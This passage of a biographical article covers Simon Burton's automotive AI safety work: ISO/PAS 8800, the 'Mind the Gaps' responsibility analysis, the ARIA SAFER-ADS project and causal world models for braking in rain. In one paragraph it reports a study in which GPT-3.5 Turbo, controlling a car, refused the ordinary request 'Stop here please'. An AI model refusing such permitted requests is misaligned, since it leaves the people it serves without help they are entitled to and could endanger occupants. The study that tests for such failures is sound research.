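ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning but gives no details on particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that most pedestrian detectors use. The project proposal, BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, had already ruled out restricting the document to specific techniques. ISO/PAS 8800 also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it offers little help to a manufacturer that has a language model write its test cases. Its chapter on tools instead covers how far engineers can trust the software they use to train and develop a model.

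*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 start from a performance requirement for the AI component, such as a permitted miss rate. That requirement must first be derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, existing standards do not provide for this derivation in cars that drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

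ISO's introduction gives a partial answer by saying that hazard and risk analysis belongs to the vehicle-level standards, but it doesn't supply the missing derivation. Hawkins's example has the same gap. It starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving a value, and arrives at 95 percent of frames without showing the calculation.

Researchers at Burton's own university, with a co-author from Jaguar Land Rover, also criticised ISO/PAS 8800. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined large language models that control a car. They found that the document has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and the expected human intent. They also judged the document's suggested methods incomplete for such models.

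Feakins and colleagues tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken words into driving commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the four, refused the request "Stop here please", while the other three chose to stop. The slowest model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took 105 seconds from speech to command. As the researchers acknowledged, testing 30 commands per model shows that such failures can happen, but not how often.

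Their argument about training data is harder to support for newer, general-purpose language models. A carmaker that buys one did not choose its training data and usually cannot inspect it, so it cannot produce the dataset records that Hawkins used as evidence. It has to rely more on testing and on monitoring the model in the car.

### Use and a successor

Researchers and suppliers have begun to try out the document. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, used it with ISO 26262 to plan an independent assessment of a machine-learning model that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery can be overcharged and, in the worst case, overheat uncontrollably. Their design adds a simple monitor without AI that can block the estimate when the voltage or temperature is dangerous. An assessor can then judge the monitor by familiar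 methods and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the model.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm studied a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned it no special safety requirements because the driver remains responsible. But they still found a hazard, because if the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. A company that used the ISO 26262 rating to decide which AI components to examine would have overlooked this software.

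These are case studies, and neither reports the approval of a production car. BSI also publishes a British edition of the document, and Sweden's standards body, SIS, issued the text unchanged as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025).

A successor was under way by late 2026. ISO marked the document for revision in February and at first considered new specifications in two parts. On 16 March it abandoned the plan for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. By then it had received a proposal for a full International Standard on the same subject. In June, Working Group 14 began a companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

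On 7 October ISO registered two parts of the new standard as projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. ISO intends later parts to add more detailed requirements for specific methods, including machine learning, which the 2024 document left out. The project entries do not name a project lead, so Burton's role in the new series is unclear.

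## York, from visiting professor to Chair of Systems Safety

Burton did most of the work on ISO/PAS 8800 while employed in Munich, but he had kept close ties with York since his doctorate there. John McDermid, one of his co-authors on the thrust reverser paper, suggested that he become a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which York ran with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. As one of 20 fellows, Burton could spend time in York. He was also a visiting professor at York from 2019, and told Hengl that he worked there with philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers.

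Burton said in *Shaping the problems that need solving to enable the safe introduction*, an undated University of York interview from his Fraunhofer years, that safety practice in several industries had become "calcified", particularly in the language of standards and the way they are set. He valued the programme because it compared industries. He called the new field "safety assurance under uncertainty" and thought that without such collaboration people would have treated his work as that of a lone voice.

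The university and the foundation launched the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in May 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists the grant as £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, which includes the earlier programme. Burton became the Centre's business lead and the university's Chair of Systems Safety. It is unclear when he started, but the University of York used both titles in its profile of him on 4 July 2024, about five weeks after it reported the launch.

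As business lead, Burton helps companies apply the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's research. He told York that the work included supporting the research programmes of multinational companies, training start-ups in systems safety and advising regulators on how to approve new technology. In August 2026, the Centre's *Our team* page still listed him in both posts and as convenor of the ISO working group. The AI Standards Hub calls him the Centre's business director, probably another name for the same job.

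### Three gaps

Burton's best-known work from his years as a visiting professor is *Mind the Gaps* (2019), a paper he wrote with McDermid, the safety researcher Ibrahim Habli, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher. *Mind the Gaps* describes three problems that arise when a machine makes decisions that people used to make, which it calls the semantic gap, the responsibility gap and the liability gap.

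One of their examples is a network used to detect pedestrians in video. In one frame, it gives an object an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26 percent probability of being a human and 67 percent of being a road sign. The car might therefore fail to brake and injure the pedestrian.

The semantic gap is the difference between what the engineers intended and what they managed to specify. They wanted the car to avoid people, but could convey this only through training examples. Burton and colleagues argued that this replaces the problem of writing a full specification with that of demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the engineers' intention. The task is harder for a car without a backup driver, because the engineers must also decide what it should do when no completely safe option is left.

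The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. The engineers chose the network and its training data, so they helped to cause the accident. But they could not foresee that the network's output would change between those two frames, and the passenger had no control over it. Burton and colleagues held that people are to blame for harm only if they both caused it and had a robust kind of control over the outcome. They proposed that designers narrow this gap through reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

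The liability gap is the risk that the injured pedestrian bears the cost. A court may be unable to hold the manufacturer, the operator or the user liable, because the system is complex and made the decision itself. The proposed remedy was "tech neutrality", the principle that the law should not treat a victim differently because a machine has replaced a person. Without this principle, a company might automate a task partly to escape liability.

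All three gaps have the same causes: the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions to the system. Manufacturers were already trying to limit each of these causes. They confined early systems to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, or to city districts with detailed maps, and checked the learned components against other sensors. Burton and colleagues pointed out that these measures result in a car that does less or needs more parts.

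In *Closing the gaps* (January 2023), Burton and McDermid extended the analysis to regulation. They traced the uncertainty in safety arguments to emergent complexity, meaning behaviour that arises when many parts interact and that nobody can predict from the parts alone. This uncertainty affects regulators as well as manufacturers, because a regulator has to decide whether to approve a car based on a safety argument that its makers know is incomplete.

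### The ARIA grant

In April 2025 the Centre announced a £460,000 grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. It funds a project called Towards Safety Assurance of Frontier AI for Automated Driving Systems (SAFER-ADS). According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the project would investigate how the most advanced AI models could be used safely in a complete automated driving system. Burton leads the team, which also includes Radu Calinescu, Kester Clegg, Jie Zou, Ioannis Stefanakos and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi.

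Most of Burton's earlier research dealt with components that do one job, such as detecting pedestrians. The team planned to find out what happens when engineers apply the same assurance methods to AI with a much broader role, testing only in simulations of real traffic scenarios. It also planned to write a safety case compatible with existing car standards.

The money comes from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, which aims to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple and others had described the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach combines a world model, which describes the AI system's environment, with a safety specification expressed in terms of that model and a verifier that calculates how far the system meets the specification. For a car, the world model would include roads, weather and other road users.

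The state of SAFER-ADS in late 2026 is unclear. Members of the team have since published papers on world models for safety assurance, but the planned simulation results and safety case do not appear to be public.

### The limits of test driving

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti explained why they wanted such models. They published it that December for a symposium held in York in February 2026. The Safety-Critical Systems Club listed Burton among the symposium's keynote and invited speakers.

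They wanted to close the gaps that conventional assurance methods leave when an autonomous system relies on AI. A calculation illustrates how hard it would be to close them by test driving alone. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars drive an average of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of driving a distance d without one is

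P(no collision) = e^(−d/m)

where m is the average distance between collisions. The manufacturer needs a test so long that a car with an average of only 3.85 million km would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it without a collision. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

d = −ln(0.05) × m ≈ 3 × m

or roughly 11.6 million km. A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 500 km a day, would need almost eight months. A single collision on the way would raise the required distance to about 18 million km. After a software update the manufacturer would have to start again, because the earlier distance is evidence about the old software.

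A company that already had 5,000 cars on the road, each driving 300 km a day, would cover the distance in about eight days. But it would be exposing the public to the risk before it had collected its evidence. The average can also hide failures in a rare condition such as heavy rain, as a detector's test score can.

Burton and his co-authors recommended extending conventional assurance with causal models of the system and its surroundings. These models should let engineers state more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and help them decide what to test.

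### A causal model of braking in rain

The York team's version is the structural causal world model (SCWM), a formal model of a system and its surroundings that records which conditions cause which others, and with what probability. A small example with invented numbers shows how one works. It has four links:

- Rain lowers the friction between tyres and road.
- Lower friction lengthens the stopping distance.
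- Higher speed also lengthens the stopping distance.
- If the stopping distance exceeds the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian, the car may hit that person.

The stopping distance D follows from basic physics:

D = v·t + v² / (2·μ·g)

Here v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². In this example, the brakes act after half a second and the car detects pedestrians at 40 metres. It rains for 20 percent of the driving time, and for a tenth of that time water on the surface makes the road very slippery.

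| Road | Friction μ | Stopping distance at 50 km/h | Stopping distance at 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 21 m | 18 m |
| Wet | 0.40 | 32 m | 26 m |
| Very slippery | 0.25 | 46 m | 38 m |

At 50 km/h the car can stop within 40 metres on dry and ordinary wet roads, but not on very slippery ones, which make up 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percent, of its driving time. The engineers can therefore set a safety requirement that the car not exceed 45 km/h in rain, or keep the limit at 50 km/h and require the detector to find pedestrians from 47 metres. The model thus helps them set the distance at which the detector must locate a person, one of the values that the 2017 safety argument had left open.

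A model that only learns patterns from recorded traffic could give the wrong answer here. Suppose human drivers slow from 50 to 40 km/h when it rains. Their stopping distance is then about 21 metres on both dry and ordinary wet roads, so rain would appear to make no difference in the recordings. An automated car that kept to 50 km/h in the rain would need 32 metres. The SCWM gives the right figure because it represents speed and friction as separate causes, so engineers can change one and hold the other fixed.

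In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) drew on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue for causal models. The main argument was that most current world models learn to predict what is likely to happen next, while a safety engineer also needs to know what would happen if visibility fell or a sensor got worse, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Zou did not consider predictive models misguided and expected future systems to need both kinds.

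*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) presented the full method. An SCWM combines logical rules, such as a speed limit in rain, with probabilities and causal links, in a form that a computer can check. It covers conditions both inside and outside the system. The team used the method to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements in examples from automated driving. They also proposed using SCWMs to verify probabilistic guarantees and to monitor a car while it drives.

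Zou and colleagues described the method as suitable for any safety-critical field and as a way to close the semantic gap. The driving examples are a narrow basis for such a broad claim. They illustrate how engineers would use an SCWM, but showing that it finds dangers that established hazard analysis methods miss would require a comparison with those methods.

### Omitted causes, size and end-to-end learning

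A causal model can mislead engineers if it leaves out a relevant condition, as the braking example does with black ice. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car at 45 km/h needs about 86 metres to stop, more than twice the longest distance in the model at that speed. Leaving out a causal link can do as much damage. If rain also cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the 45 km/h limit no longer protects pedestrians on very slippery roads, even though every number in the table is still correct.

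Better estimates of how often it rains would not reveal either mistake. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot by itself resolve errors in its structure. It recommends that the system check whether current evidence supports the model's premises and, if not, gather more information, revise its plan or decline to act. For example, a car whose wheels slip unexpectedly could slow down before anyone has worked out why.

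Burton and his co-authors accepted that some assurance uncertainty will always remain, because the environment and the system are too complex to describe completely. They proposed "reflective", iterative assurance, in which engineers keep re-examining the argument as evidence arrives and are open about how strong or weak its claims are. This is a reasonable way to handle surprises, but regulators cannot use it to predict how many there will be. A manufacturer still has to decide when the model is complete enough for the car to go on sale.

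The size of the model is a more practical problem. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations. But if each condition has at most three direct causes, a causal model needs at most eight probabilities for each, or 160 in total. Engineers still have to decide which conditions influence which others, and there are 190 pairs to consider. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested that AI could help to build world models. This would save labour, but someone would have to check the causal links that the AI proposed.

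End-to-end learning poses a different difficulty because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to which the 40-metre requirement could apply. A conventional automated car has separate components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, so engineers can give each one its own requirement. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking.

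An SCWM is still useful in that case because it describes the car's behaviour on the road as well as its internal parts. Engineers can require the whole car to stop within 40 metres and test whether it does. The monitoring that Zou and colleagues proposed could also work alongside the network, for example by overriding it when the car exceeds 45 km/h in rain. Such a monitor needs its own reliable information about rain and speed. It cannot help when the car keeps to the limit but the network fails to brake for a pedestrian, unless the monitor can detect pedestrians itself.

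### Views on AI risk

Burton's public statements on AI risk mostly concern machines that can physically injure people. When he joined Fraunhofer IKS in 2020, Hengl asked him whether public worries about the safety of AI were justified. He said they partly were. His concern was machine learning, with its loosely specified tasks, opaque calculations and imprecise answers, not "nightmare scenarios like in Hollywood movies" in which hyperintelligent robots rule over humans. He added that how much safety people demand depends on the benefit they expect, so society as a whole has to discuss it.

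He gave more weight to existential risk in the University of York profile of July 2024. He said safe AI was "not only about existential risk posed by runaway super-intelligent systems", a subject he associated with "more dystopian minded" researchers, but added that "we should not underestimate this risk either". He wanted equal attention for the many systems that can already harm their users or bystanders, and thought solving those problems would also benefit healthcare and road safety.

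The two remarks differ in tone, but they do not show that Burton changed his mind. In 2020 he explained his worries about the machine learning then in use, without saying whether a superintelligent system could one day be dangerous. In 2024 he listed what organisations should know about safe AI. He gave no probability or date in either remark.

His statements from 2025 and 2026 are about assurance. When York announced the ARIA grant, he said that traditional software assurance was "insufficient for complex AI systems operating in ambiguous real-world scenarios", and that current ways of verifying AI relied on data that might be flawed. In the 2024 profile, though, he was optimistic that AI could be introduced step by step into systems that demand very high reliability.
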